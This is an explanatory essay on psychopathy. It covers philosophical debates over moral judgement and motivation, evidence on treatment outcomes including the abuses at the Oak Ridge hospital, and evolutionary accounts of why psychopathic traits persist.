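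Jasser points out that the patients' problems extend far beyond morality. EVR needed two hours to get ready for work, and shaving and washing his hair could take up a whole day. She suggests that internalists should widen their claim to cover judgements of what one ought to do all things considered, whether the reasons are moral or prudential. But if EVR judged that he ought to go to work and had no motivation at all to go, he would be a counterexample to the wider claim too. Her observation about the patients is more useful to Smith, who can treat such a general failure as practical irrationality.

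Roskies therefore needs patients who make ordinary moral judgements about their own situation and have no motivation to act on them. The evidence that they make ordinary judgements is fairly good, despite their unusual answers to some dilemmas, but the evidence that they have no motivation is much weaker.

### Psychopaths and "inverted commas" judgements

Psychopaths look like better candidates for amoralists. A psychopathic swindler who spends months deceiving a widow has no general difficulty carrying out plans. If he sincerely judges that cheating her is wrong but this judgement does not motivate him at all, strong internalism is false. If he is also practically rational, Smith's version of internalism is false too.

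In 1952 the British philosopher R. M. Hare (not the psychologist Robert Hare) described a way to resist such examples. People sometimes use a moral word in "inverted commas", to report what others think. An atheist may say that missing church is "sinful", meaning only that believers call it that. When Martin says that cheating a widow is wrong, perhaps he means only that most people condemn it. Smith similarly claims that amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail".

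Blair's early finding that psychopathic offenders did not distinguish moral rules from conventions seemed to support this. Later studies did not confirm it, and psychopathic people's answers to moral questions are usually close to normal. But normal answers don't refute R. M. Hare's suggestion. An anthropologist who had studied a community's morality could answer as its members do without sharing any of their views. A test would distinguish Martin from such an anthropologist only if he had to give his own opinion and had no reason to hide it.

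Each side can easily assume what it is trying to prove. An internalist who dismisses Martin's judgement because it doesn't move him has assumed that real moral judgements motivate. An externalist who accepts it because Martin uses "wrong" correctly has assumed that using the word correctly is enough for a real moral judgement.

Bromwich attacks the externalist's assumption with an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A man she calls Albert can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone, but he thinks they are works of art or religious objects and that most would collapse if someone sat on them. He applies the word correctly without properly understanding what a sofa is. Martin might likewise identify wrong acts correctly without understanding wrongness. The example shows that correct use does not guarantee understanding, but it gives no reason to think that Martin in particular misunderstands.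 Albert reveals his mistake as soon as he talks about what sofas are for, while Martin may say nothing odd about morality.

### Kumar's natural-kind answer

In *Psychopathy and internalism*, Victor Kumar (2016) tries to avoid both assumptions by treating moral judgement as a natural kind, a category in nature that scientists can investigate. People once identified gold by its colour and weight. Chemists later discovered its atomic structure, which let them tell it from lookalikes without arguing about the meaning of "gold". Kumar thinks psychologists can likewise find out what ordinary moral judgements have in common and then check whether psychopaths' judgements have it too.

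Kumar takes his standard largely from research on the difference between moral and conventional rules. He concludes that, by this standard, psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not entirely absent. They are therefore not clear counterexamples to internalism.

Kumar does not think this rescues internalism, because internalists cannot explain why psychopaths' moral judgement is impaired. He also rejects a possible internalist reply, that the more fully someone makes a moral judgement, the more it motivates her. Two people may both fully believe that secret government surveillance is wrong, though only one cares enough to campaign against it.

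Kumar's method is fairer than assuming that internalism or externalism is true, but his conclusion depends on psychopathic people having difficulty telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention, a deficit that later researchers have struggled to find. If most psychopathic people can make this distinction, then by his standard there is no reason to call their moral judgements incomplete, and they are again possible counterexamples to internalism.

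The method also requires moral judgement to be a single kind of thing. Sackris cites Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley, who argue that nothing unites all moral judgements at any level. Condemning a murder, a broken promise and disrespect for the dead may involve different mental processes, each of which people also use outside morality. If so, asking whether psychopaths make real moral judgements may be like asking whether a plant is a real weed. Researchers could still study narrower groups, such as judgements about harm, but findings about one group might not apply to the others.

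Even if psychopathic people make full moral judgements, externalists still have to show that these judgements don't motivate them at all. The students with strong psychopathic traits gave ordinary answers about what was acceptable but different answers about what they would do, as an externalist would predict. But a weak moral motive that lost to a stronger one would produce the same answers. Whether strong internalism is false depends on the difference between a very weak motive and none, which choices, brain scans and skin responses cannot reliably detect.

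### Nichols's argument against rationalism

Philosophers also use psychopathy in a dispute about where moral judgement comes from. Sentimentalists think it depends on emotion, and rationalists think it depends on reason. Smith, a rationalist, makes two separate claims. The first is that when people call an act morally required, they mean that reason requires it. The second is that such requirements of reason exist.

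In 2002 Shaun Nichols argued that psychopaths are a problem for rationalism. They seem to reason about as well as other people, but they lack ordinary moral concern and, on Blair's evidence, have impaired moral judgement. If their reasoning is intact but their emotional responses are impaired, emotion is the more likely source of the problem, which would mean that moral judgement depends partly on emotion.

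Zarpentine directs a similar argument at Smith's claim that reason requires people to be moral. If it does, fully rational people should end up wanting the same things in moral matters, but a rational psychopath would not. Smith can reply that such a person is intellectually arrogant, since he can't explain why his opinion about what rational people would want is better than everyone else's. Zarpentine answers that the psychopath may reasonably doubt that rational people would ever agree, and that even agreement would not prove much if people reached it through changes in feeling. He quotes the philosopher Richard Rorty's view that much recent moral progress came from people being more easily moved by "sad and sentimental stories".

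### Whether psychopaths' practical reason is also impaired

Heidi Maibom replied to Nichols in 2005 that psychopathic people are often bad at practical reasoning, which means working out what to do and doing it. They fail to take the steps their own goals require, or pursue goals that conflict. An intelligence test would not detect this. Cleckley's patient Chester, whom Jasser discusses, hated confinement but kept behaving in ways that got him confined. If psychopaths are irrational about their own interests, a rationalist can explain their immorality by the same weakness.

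In a related argument, Kennett held that the core of moral motivation is taking reasons seriously, including reasons that come from other people's interests or from one's own future. Someone who ignores his own future wants may just as easily ignore his neighbour's present ones. She contrasted psychopaths with autistic people, who may have difficulty reading others but are often conscientious and concerned to do what is right. She took this to suggest that morality does not require empathy. The comparison is weaker than it seemed, because many autistic people readily share others' emotions.

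The evidence on planning and self-control supports Maibom and Kennett only in part, because the deficits are associated with the lifestyle and antisocial traits of psychopathy. The rationalist explanation therefore fits Dean, who is impulsive, better than Martin, who can plan a fraud carefully and wait for the money. Yet Martin's lack of concern most needs explaining, since Dean feels bad about the people he hurts.

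Rationalists could point to Blair's study of choices between pictures, in which errors were related to Factor 1. This suggests that people like Martin may also learn poorly from their own gains and losses. But a slightly higher rate of errors in a points game hardly explains indifference to a widow's poverty. Rationalists would need to show that the same fault in reasoning produces both the errors and the indifference.

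### What near-normal moral judgement means for both sides

Nichols's argument depends on psychopathic people having clearly impaired moral judgement, but the pooled correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual judgement does not support this. The finding might even seem to refute sentimentalism, because if psychopaths lack emotion and still judge much as other people do, perhaps emotion is unnecessary for moral judgement.

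That conclusion would be premature, because the known emotional deficits are also small. Suppose psychopathy correlates with emotional response at -0.22, the figure Kozhuharova and colleagues found for Factor 1 and responses to threat. Suppose also that emotional response correlates with ordinary moral judgement at 0.5, which would be a strong relation. If emotion were the only link, psychopathy would correlate with unusual judgement at 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11, close to the observed 0.14. The calculation is only an illustration, since responses to threat are not responses to distress and the 0.5 is invented, but it shows that a sentimentalist should expect only a small difference in judgement. A slight weakness in reasoning could produce a difference of the same size, so the result does not favour Nichols over Maibom.

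Near-normal scores are a bigger problem for Jesse Prinz, who uses sentimentalism to defend internalism. He argues that moral judgements motivate because they consist of emotional attitudes, which motivate. He supports this partly by claiming that psychopaths' emotional deficits make them insensitive to crimes against people, but psychopathic prisoners condemned intended harm as strongly as other prisoners did. Prinz also cites evidence that people feel emotions when they make moral judgements, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that emotions might accompany the judgements without being part of them.

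Both sides also use ambiguous phrases. David Shoemaker argues that psychopaths' emotional deficiency makes them insensitive to moral reasons and therefore not criminally responsible. In *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, Finlay (2011) objects that Shoemaker either changes the meaning of his terms or contradicts the evidence. "Insensitive to moral reasons", for example, could mean that Martin can't see why the widow's poverty counts against cheating her, or that he sees it and remains unmoved. Ordinary scores on moral tests are some evidence against the first reading but leave the second open.

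Sentimentalists can also claim that people need emotion to learn morality, even if they can later judge without it. Roskies's account of the vmPFC suggests something similar. This claim is consistent with EVR keeping his moral beliefs, but it predicts that anyone whose emotional responses were very weak from early childhood would have trouble learning morality. To test it, researchers would need to find such people among those with high Factor 1 scores and ask them about unfamiliar wrongs that nobody had taught them to condemn. If they judged these cases as other people do, they must have learned to recognise harm in some other way.

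## Whether treatment helps psychopathic people or makes them worse

If psychopathic people did not learn in childhood to mind hurting others, therapists might try to teach them as adults. Many clinicians have thought this hopeless. *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients* (Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey, 2002) quotes the psychiatrist Otto Kernberg, who wrote in 1998 that the prognosis was "practically zero". Other researchers argued that therapy makes psychopathic people more dangerous. Their main evidence came from Oak Ridge, the maximum-security part of a psychiatric hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario.

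### What happened at Oak Ridge

In 1965 the hospital hired the psychiatrist Elliott Barker to set up a therapeutic community, in which patients share decisions and help to treat one another. The British psychiatrist Maxwell Jones had developed this idea in the 1940s and 1950s, and Barker added drugs, confinement and physical force. The fullest account of the results is Morgan's (2020) judgment in *Barker v. Barker*, a lawsuit that 28 former patients brought against Barker, his successor Gary Maier and the province of Ontario.

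Barker wanted staff to stay out of therapy. The unit had about three nurses for 150 patients, and patients known as "teachers" did most of the daily work. Douglas Tate, a psychologist who ran the unit for a time, agreed in court that nine times out of ten these teachers were psychopaths. Patients also decided when to put someone in restraints and for how long.

Barker intended the drug programme to break down patients' psychological defences. He and his colleagues gave them amphetamines, alcohol, scopolamine (which can cause delirium) and, from 1967, LSD. Patients hallucinated, vomited and went without sleep, sometimes strapped at the wrist to another patient. In 1975 Maier gave LSD to 26 men at once.

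Groups of patients also spent up to 11 days naked in the Total Encounter Capsule, a soundproof, windowless room of about eight feet by ten where the light never went off. They took their food through straws in the wall while other patients watched through a one-way mirror. Men who broke the rules or seemed uncooperative went into a discipline programme, which began with several days alone in a bare cell. They then sat on a hard floor in sessions of about four hours, during which they could move only four times, with a teacher's permission. A man could leave the programme only after 14 consecutive days without a mistake.

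Patients signed consent forms for some of this, but those who refused to take part could expect to wait much longer for release. Morgan concluded that their consent fell well below the ethical standards of the time. He described the programmes as an ineffective mixture of treatment and experiment, and found at least one of Barker, Maier and the province liable to each plaintiff. McKiernan (2022) reports in *Court of Appeal decision 'monumental victory' for psychiatric patients* that damages ranged from $1,000 to $2.7 million.

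The Court of Appeal narrowed these findings in 2022. Blaney McMurtry's *Court of Appeal Summaries* (2022) explains that the court agreed the defendants had breached their duty to act in the patients' interests, except in the case of one man who had never been in any of the programmes. The court upheld the findings of battery only for the nine patients to whom the doctors had given drugs directly, and reversed the findings of assault. In *His Majesty the King in Right of Ontario v. Reginald Barker* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal.

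### The comparison of treated and untreated men

Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992), in *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, studied 176 men who had spent at least two years in the therapeutic community. They matched most of these men with untreated offenders of similar age, criminal record and offence, nearly all of whom had gone to prison instead. They scored the PCL-R from hospital files and followed the men for an average of about ten years. The table, based on figures in Skeem and colleagues, shows how many reoffended.

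| Group | Violent offence, treated | Violent offence, untreated | Any offence, treated | Any offence, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic | 77% | 55% | 87% | 90% |
| Not psychopathic | 22% | 39% | 44% | 58% |

Treatment was associated with less violence among the non-psychopathic patients but more among the psychopathic ones. Hare wrote in 1993 that therapy may make psychopaths worse, and that most programmes give them little more than new excuses and "new insights into human vulnerability". This explanation fits the popular description of psychopathy. If someone understands people without caring about them, lessons about feelings might only make them better at exploiting others.

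### Whether therapy teaches psychopaths to manipulate

Rice and colleagues measured reoffending, not skill at manipulation, so their study cannot show that the men became better manipulators. Their results also do not fit that explanation especially well. A man who had learned to exploit people's feelings might commit more fraud or talk his way out of more arrests, but it is less clear why he would commit more assaults.

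There are other ways the programme could have made psychopathic men more violent. Some of them spent years controlling drugged and frightened patients. Psychopathic men were also more likely than other patients to be placed in the discipline programme or in seclusion. Skeem and colleagues point out that these punishments predicted later reoffending, and that apparently nobody had checked whether they accounted for the programme's effect.

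It is also uncertain whether the programme caused the difference, because the men were not randomly assigned to it. One group went to a psychiatric hospital and the other mostly to prison, so they may have differed in mental illness, drug use or other ways that the matching missed. Examiners scored the PCL-R from files, and it is hard to judge whether a man is glib or has shallow emotions without meeting him. Scoring errors would usually hide a difference between psychopathic and other patients, so they do not easily explain the result, but they make it less clear which traits mattered.

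The courts had similar trouble deciding what the programme had caused. Morgan found that the drugs had turned one patient into a rapist and mass murderer. The Court of Appeal rejected this finding because the man had committed dangerous sexual crimes before he arrived.

Two later studies seemed to support the manipulation theory. In 2000 Hare and colleagues reported on 278 men in seven English prisons, some of whom had taken short courses in anger management and social skills. Among men with high Factor 1 scores, 86 per cent of those who took the courses reoffended within two years, compared with 59 per cent of those who did not. But the researchers found a similar pattern for educational and vocational courses, which are unlikely to teach men how to exploit people's feelings. The prisons also did not assign men to courses at random, and the effect of treatment did not depend on total psychopathy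 scores.

In 1999 Michael Seto and Howard Barbaree studied 283 sex offenders who had attended a treatment programme in Kingston, Ontario. Men with high psychopathy scores who behaved well in treatment were more than five times as likely to commit a serious new offence as the other men combined. This suggested that some psychopathic men had fooled their therapists. However, the study had no untreated group, so it could not show that treatment had made anyone worse. In 2005, after following the men for longer and using more complete records, Barbaree no longer found that good behaviour in treatment predicted reoffending.

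### Salekin's optimistic review

In 2002 the psychologist Randall Salekin reviewed more than 40 treatment studies and reached a much more hopeful conclusion. The average success rate was 62 per cent across all treatments, compared with 20 per cent in control groups. It was 57 per cent in studies that used the PCL-R, but only 25 per cent for therapeutic communities. Longer treatment tended to be more successful.

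These figures are weaker evidence for treatment than they seem. The 62 per cent and the 20 per cent come largely from different studies, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of treatment. Researchers had also defined psychopathy in many ways, and some had studied juvenile delinquents instead. Grant Harris and Marnie Rice, who had worked on the Oak Ridge study, objected in 2006 that much of the evidence consisted of case reports without a comparison group, in which therapists judged their own patients. A therapist's opinion is a particularly poor measure of success with psychopathic people, because they are known for making a good impression.

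In 2004, Karen D'Silva, Conor Duggan and Lucy McCarthy examined the claim that treatment makes psychopathic people worse. To find out whether treatment harms psychopathic people in particular, researchers need four groups: treated and untreated people with high psychopathy scores, and treated and untreated people with low scores. Without the untreated high scorers, for example, a high reoffending rate after treatment may show only that psychopathic people reoffend more often. The team found 24 studies that used a version of Hare's checklist, but very few had all four groups. They concluded that nobody had established the claim.

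### Programmes that try to reduce violence

Martin, who feels no remorse, might stop robbing people because he has come to care about their fear, or because he has decided that robbery is not worth another ten years in prison. His victims would be safer in either case, but only in the first would he care more about others. Most programmes for psychopathic offenders aim for the second kind. The psychologist Stephen Wong developed one of the best known, the Violence Reduction Program, in Saskatoon. Its staff work on problems that lead to violence, such as anger, drug use and beliefs that excuse violence, and do not try to change callousness itself.

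In 1990 James Ogloff, Wong and a colleague reported on 80 men in an earlier, more conventional therapeutic community at the same hospital. Psychopathic men were less motivated and improved less than non-psychopathic men, but they also stayed for only 104 days on average, compared with 242. They may have received less treatment despite needing more.

Mark Olver and Wong later found that many psychopathic offenders could complete treatment. In their 2009 study, which followed 156 sex offenders for about ten years, psychopathic men who dropped out of treatment were more likely to commit a new violent offence than those who finished. In 2013 Olver and colleagues studied 152 high-risk violent offenders who had attended the Violence Reduction Program. Those who made more progress on problems linked to violence were less likely to be violent after release, even after the researchers allowed for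 their psychopathy scores. Men with higher scores on the affective facet tended to make less progress.

These results are promising, but the men who finished treatment or made progress may have been less dangerous to begin with. The same problem affects a study of 220 adolescent sex offenders, published in 2000. Among those with high psychopathy scores, 30 per cent of those who completed treatment reoffended violently, compared with 80 per cent of those who did not. Boys who walk out of treatment, or whom staff expel for fighting, may already be more likely to attack someone.

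Skeem and colleagues studied ordinary outpatient care instead. Their sample of 871 psychiatric patients included 195 who were potentially psychopathic and 72 who were psychopathic. They adjusted statistically for differences between patients who received more treatment and those who received less. Psychopathic patients who got enough treatment seemed as likely as other patients to become less violent. The researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured, but they found no sign that therapy made these patients worse.

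Some of the strongest results come from the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin, which takes boys whom ordinary juvenile prisons cannot manage. Its staff try to break a cycle in which punishment makes a boy more defiant and his defiance brings more punishment. They watch the boys' behaviour closely and quickly reward improvements with extra privileges. In 2006 Michael Caldwell and colleagues compared 141 boys with strong psychopathic traits, 56 of whom had received this treatment and 85 of whom had received the usual services in juvenile prisons. Over two years, the boys who had received the usual services were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offence in the community.

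In an overlapping study of 248 boys, not all of whom had strong psychopathic traits, the comparison group went on to kill 16 people and the Mendota group killed nobody. Killings are rare, so chance may have affected this comparison, and the boys were not randomly assigned in either study. Caldwell's team adjusted for differences between the groups, but other researchers still need to test the programme elsewhere. If the results hold up, they would show that boys with strong psychopathic traits can become less violent after treatment, but not that they have begun to care about their victims.

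### A randomised trial of mentalisation-based treatment

Randomised trials with offenders are rare. National Elf Service's *Mentalisation-based therapy for anti-social personality disorder shows promise in rare prison-based trial* cites a review of 14,000 applications to British research ethics committees over two years. Only 100 involved people in prison or on probation, and only three of those tested a treatment.

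One of the largest such trials, published in The Lancet Psychiatry in 2025, tested mentalisation-based treatment. This treatment aims to improve people's ability to recognise and understand mental states in themselves and others (Bateman, O'Connell and colleagues, 2016, *A randomised controlled trial of mentalization-based treatment versus structured clinical management*). For example, a man who takes a stranger's stare as an insult might learn to consider other reasons for it before he reacts.

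The trial involved 313 men on probation in England and Wales, all with antisocial personality disorder and a recent pattern of aggression. Researchers randomly assigned 157 to mentalisation-based treatment plus ordinary probation and 156 to ordinary probation alone. *Cost-effectiveness of a mentalisation-based treatment for antisocial personality disorder* (Barrett, Simes and colleagues, 2026) reports that aggression scores were significantly lower in the treatment group after 12 months and over the full two years. The assessors did not know which treatment each man had received.

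Random assignment makes this trial better evidence about cause than the earlier studies. But 205 of the 313 men had no aggression score at 12 months, and 157 had none at 24 months. Barrett and colleagues found similar proportions of incomplete records in the two groups, which is reassuring, but the men who stayed in touch may still have responded differently from those who lost contact. The groups did not differ significantly in quality of life or total costs. The trial's main report, *Mentalisation-based treatment for antisocial personality disorder in males convicted of an offence* (2025), calls for research on whether the benefits last and apply to other people.

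The trial did not test treatment for psychopathy. About a fifth of people with antisocial personality disorder meet the PCL-R criteria, so perhaps 60 of the 313 men would have, although the number could differ in a group chosen for aggression. An average improvement could come entirely from the other men.

There is also reason to expect a different result in psychopathic men. Bateman and colleagues describe the ability to understand mental states as impaired in antisocial personality disorder, and the meta-analysis by Campos and colleagues found it more impaired in antisocial groups than in psychopathic ones. A man like Dean, who lashes out because he misreads people, might benefit more than Martin, who usually reads them well enough. If Hare's explanation of Oak Ridge were right, the treatment might even help Martin exploit people. Researchers could test this by measuring psychopathy at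 the start of a trial and recording fraud and manipulation as well as aggression.

### Whether treatment can increase concern for others

Parents may have a better chance than prison therapists of changing how much a person cares about others, because callous-unemotional traits are less settled in young children. In 2005 David Hawes and Mark Dadds taught parenting skills to the families of 56 boys aged four to eight with conduct problems. Boys with strong callous-unemotional traits responded about as well as the others to praise and rewards, but they responded less well to time-out (brief removal from an activity as punishment) and showed less emotion during it.

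Eva Kimonis and colleagues used this idea to adapt an existing programme for children aged three to six. They coached parents to be warmer and to rely more on rewards, and taught the children to recognise and respond to emotions. In a pilot study of 23 families, parents reported fewer conduct problems, weaker callous-unemotional traits and more empathy after treatment. But the pilot had no comparison group, and parents who have worked hard on a programme may be inclined to see improvement.

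A 2023 meta-analysis by Samantha Perlstein and colleagues covered 60 studies with more than 9,000 children and adolescents. Treatment reduced disruptive behaviour by similar amounts in those with strong and weak callous-unemotional traits, although those with strong traits had more problems before and after treatment. Overall, treatment did not significantly reduce the traits themselves, but programmes that worked with parents reduced them slightly.

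Attention training might help psychopathic people if they miss other people's distress because they focus too narrowly on a goal. In 2015 Arielle Baskin-Sommers and colleagues gave prisoners six weeks of computer exercises. Some exercises trained them to notice changes in context, such as a rule that no longer applied, and others to control emotional reactions. Psychopathic prisoners who practised noticing context improved on the exercises and on some tests they had not practised. The study did not show that they became kinder or committed fewer crimes after release.

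The evidence that treatment can reduce violence is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can increase concern for others. Nobody has shown a lasting increase in concern among psychopathic adults. A convincing test would randomly assign people with high Factor 1 scores to treatment and check months later whether they helped or spared someone when they had nothing to gain and thought nobody was watching.

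## Whether psychopathy evolved as a strategy or is a disorder

Therapists who try to make psychopathic people care more about others usually assume that something in these people has gone wrong. Some evolutionary researchers think instead that natural selection may have favoured a small number of people who exploit others without guilt.

### Why exploiters might stay rare

Mealey (1995), in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, set out the best-known version of the idea that psychopathy evolved as a strategy. She began by asking why people feel guilt and affection. Someone who cheats a partner gains once, but others may hear about it and refuse to deal with him. Guilt and affection protect people's reputations by keeping them honest even when cheating would benefit them in the short term.

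When most people are honest, someone without moral feelings can benefit from exploiting their trust. But as exploiters become more common, people grow more suspicious and exploiters meet one another more often, so exploitation brings less benefit. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a trait's success depends on how common it is.

A toy case with invented numbers shows how exploiters could stay rare if they have fewer surviving children as they become more common. Suppose cooperators always average 2.5 surviving children, while exploiters average 3 − 50p, where p is the exploiters' share of the population. The two are equal when 3 − 50p = 2.5, which gives p = 0.01, or 1 per cent. If children take after their parents, exploiters become more common below that share and less common above it.

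| Share of exploiters | Exploiters earn | Cooperators earn | Share in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.75 | 2.5 | 0.55% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 2% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.61% |

Exploiters leave more children than cooperators when they make up less than 1 per cent of the population and fewer when they make up more, so their share tends to return to 1 per cent. At that level both groups leave the same number of children on average, so this theory does not require psychopathic people to have more children than others today.

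The balance falls at 1 per cent only because of the numbers chosen. If exploiters earned 3 − 10p, it would fall at 5 per cent. Jurjako's *Is psychopathy a harmful dysfunction?* cites a model by Colman and Wilson in which exploiters had to stay below 2 per cent of the population, and notes that this fits an estimate of about 1 per cent for psychopathy. The match is weak evidence, because the rate of psychopathy also depends on where researchers put the cut-off.

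The choice of game matters too. Mealey used the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does better in a single round by cheating, whatever the partner does. Cheats would therefore take over unless people could avoid or punish them. Andrew Colman objected in 1995 that her two-person game was inappropriate, according to an abstract on PhilArchive. His later model with Wilson used a game in which two aggressive players harm each other when they meet, which directly limits their numbers.

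### Mealey's two routes to psychopathy

Mealey thought selection had produced primary and secondary psychopaths in different ways. Primary psychopaths have a strong genetic disposition to exploit others, so they should appear at a similar low rate in every culture and social class. Secondary psychopaths have a milder disposition and turn to exploitation after a harsh upbringing, especially if they cannot compete honestly for status or partners, so their numbers should rise and fall with social conditions.

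In *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, Crusio (1995) argued that Mealey's account is contradictory because it places both types on one genetic continuum, and a single trait in one population cannot have two different stable strategies. Ene, Wong and Salali add in *Is it good to be bad?* (2022) that the standard examples of frequency-dependent selection involve distinct types. Some male bluegill sunfish, for instance, grow large and care for young, while small "sneakers" mate quickly and leave. Psychopathic traits, by contrast, vary by degree, with no clear line between exploiters and everyone else.

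Mealey's account offers a reason someone might understand people without caring about them. She suggested that primary psychopaths predict other people's behavior from general odds, as a professional gambler predicts cards. As support, she described a 1970 experiment by Geis and Levy in which participants guessed how others had answered a questionnaire about manipulating people. Manipulative participants guessed more accurately, but only because they assumed everyone was about average. Less manipulative participants could tell the manipulative from the trusting, but overestimated how trusting both groups were.

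This kind of knowledge would suit a swindler who keeps moving to new towns, since he only needs to know what people are usually like. It would help him less in choosing a reliable business partner. However, the experiment did not select people for psychopathy, so it is more an illustration of Mealey's idea than evidence for it.

### Three rival explanations

Life history theory is about how living things divide limited time and energy between growth, survival, reproduction and care of offspring. Where life is likely to be short, people who have children early and take immediate rewards may leave more descendants than those who plan for old age. On this view, a harsh childhood pushes some people towards a "fast" strategy of risk-taking, many sexual partners and little parental care. One version proposes that repeated stress can eventually dampen a child's stress response, making the child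 less sensitive to danger and disapproval.

Ene and colleagues note a weakness in this approach. Psychologists often rely on intuition about which traits belong to a fast strategy, whereas biologists use mathematical models to work out when such a strategy would increase reproductive success.

Psychopathy may instead slightly reduce the number of descendants people leave, while new mutations keep replacing the genes that selection removes. Suppose mutations made one child in 10,000 psychopathic, and psychopathic people passed on the condition but left 1 per cent fewer descendants. Psychopathy would settle at 1 per cent of the population, because selection would then remove 1 per cent of that 1 per cent, or one in 10,000, each generation, which is as many as mutation adds. These numbers are also invented, and many genes contribute to psychopathic traits, but the example produces the same stable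 rate as Mealey's theory without assuming any benefit from exploitation. Crusio (2004), in *The sociobiology of sociopathy*, likewise argued that at least one other hypothesis explains Mealey's data equally well.

Psychopathy could also be a by-product of normal variation. People differ in boldness, sympathy and self-control, and a few will have an unfortunate combination of these traits even if selection never favoured it. In *Is psychopathy a disorder or an adaptation?*, Leedom and Hartoonian Almas (2012) suggest that selection favoured social dominance and that psychopathy is a side effect.

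The table gives the most natural prediction of each account, though supporters could adjust several of them.

| Account | Number of children | Treatment of relatives | Early adversity | Signs of disturbed development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare exploiters | About the same as other people when the population is in balance | Limits serious harm to them | Matters for secondary psychopaths, but little for primary ones | No more than usual |
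| Fast life strategy | More or earlier children, especially in harsh conditions | Limits serious harm to them, but gives children little care | Common, and a cause | No more than adversity itself would produce |
| Mutation and selection | Fewer surviving children | No special restraint | Not required | More than usual |
| By-product | Depends on the traits involved | No special restraint | Not required | No more than usual |

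### Violence against relatives

Genes can spread through a person's relatives as well as through his own children. Suppose a theft lets a man raise one extra child but leaves his brother with three fewer. Brothers share about half of the genes that vary between people, so the theft's effect on the spread of the man's genes is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. Selection would work against robbing a brother in this case, but not against robbing a stranger. If psychopathy is a successful strategy, we would expect psychopathic people to direct their worst behaviour at non-relatives.

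Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2012), in *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy*, tested this with the files of 289 violent men assessed at the Penetanguishene hospital, the same institution as Oak Ridge. Men with higher PCL-R scores tended to have less closely related victims. The pattern held when the researchers excluded sexual assaults, so incest avoidance did not explain it.

But only 41 of the men had attacked a blood relative, and psychopathic men were less likely to have lived with their families. When the researchers excluded the 49 men who had lived with relatives, the result was no longer significant (*p* = 0.065).

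The hospital sample is also a problem because some of the men had schizophrenia or other serious conditions, and Krupp and colleagues cite evidence that violence against relatives is associated with mental illness. If men with low psychopathy scores had more often attacked a parent while severely ill, psychopathic men would seem to spare their relatives by comparison. The PCL-R also gives points for committing many types of crime, so a man who killed his father after an otherwise peaceful life would probably score low.

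Leedom and Hartoonian Almas replied that psychopathic people can harm their families without attacking them. In memoirs, wives and grown-up children of highly psychopathic people described financial exploitation and emotional abuse as well as violence. People with bad experiences are more likely to write such memoirs, so the memoirs cannot show how common the harm is. The memoirs also described less psychopathic relatives helping psychopathic ones. Leedom and Hartoonian Almas suggested that this help may partly explain why psychopathy persists.

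In *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder* (2013), Krupp's team answered that a successful exploiter does not have to help his relatives, as long as the harm he does them does not outweigh his gains. They agreed that nobody had good data on non-violent harm. Without such data, the study gives some reason to doubt that psychopathic men attack people indiscriminately, but little reason to think that they evolved to spare their families.

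### Handedness and disturbed development

Infection or a lack of oxygen around birth can disturb a baby's brain development. Such problems also seem to make people slightly less likely to be right-handed, so researchers sometimes use handedness as a rough sign of them. Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021), in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, pooled 16 comparisons covering 1,818 people. They reasoned that if psychopathy is a disorder, psychopaths should be left-handed or mixed-handed more often than other people.

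The differences below are in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that fewer people in the more psychopathic group were right-handed.

| People compared | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Community members with high and low psychopathy scores | 0.01 | -0.24 to 0.26 |
| Psychopathic and other offenders | 0.09 | -0.05 to 0.23 |
| Psychopathic and other mental health patients | -0.10 | -0.80 to 0.61 |

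None of these differences is significant, but that is weak support for an evolved strategy, because handedness is a poor sign of disorder even where the link is well established. The corresponding difference between people with schizophrenia and healthy people is only 0.24, enough to raise the rate of left-handedness from about 10.6 per cent to 15.5 per cent. The community results are compatible with a difference that large. The offender results narrowly exclude one, but they compare psychopathic offenders with other offenders, who may also have had disturbed development. That would hide a difference between psychopathic offenders and the general public.

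Three-quarters of the samples gave no information on whether the psychopathic participants had another mental illness. Pullman and colleagues found hints that offenders with higher Factor 1 scores were more often right-handed and those with higher Factor 2 scores less often, but neither result was quite statistically significant, and the Factor 1 result depended on leaving out one study. *Handedness in schizophrenia and affective disorders* cites a study of more than 35,000 Dutch twins that linked mixed-handedness to delayed development and to externalising problems, such as aggression and rule-breaking. That link fits the Factor 2 result, but it does not show that such problems cause psychopathy.

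A 2001 study by Martin Lalumière and colleagues measured development more directly and found that offenders with higher psychopathy scores had fewer complications at birth and more symmetrical bodies. This is evidence against the mutation account, which predicts more disturbed development. But the adaptation and by-product accounts both predict no increase in these problems, so finding no increase, however conclusively, would not show that psychopathy is an adaptation.

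### Children, health and early adversity

Researchers often treat having many sexual partners as a sign of reproductive success, but a man with 20 partners who uses contraception may have no children. Ene and colleagues found few studies that counted children, and the results conflicted. In one study of people past reproductive age, those with stronger psychopathic traits had more children. In another community sample, people with higher psychopathy scores had fewer, after adjustment for age. In a third, people with stronger interpersonal traits, such as charm and deceit, had more children but fewer grandchildren. If this last result is right, counting only children could overstate the reproductive success of people with psychopathic traits.

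In a 2017 study of male convicts, Ene and colleagues reported that men with stronger interpersonal traits had more children, while those with stronger affective traits, such as callousness, had fewer. Callousness was associated with more children only among men whose families had misused drugs or alcohol. Jurjako cites the study as evidence that both groups of traits can increase reproduction, but for callousness, this interpretation fits only the men from such families.

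The life history account would predict the finding about callousness and family background. Studies that follow children into adulthood also link psychopathy to poor neighbourhoods, criminal parents and young mothers. But parents can pass on genes as well as hardship, and Wootton's study of parenting suggested that upbringing matters less for callous-unemotional children. Adversity may therefore explain more about people like Dean than about people like Martin.

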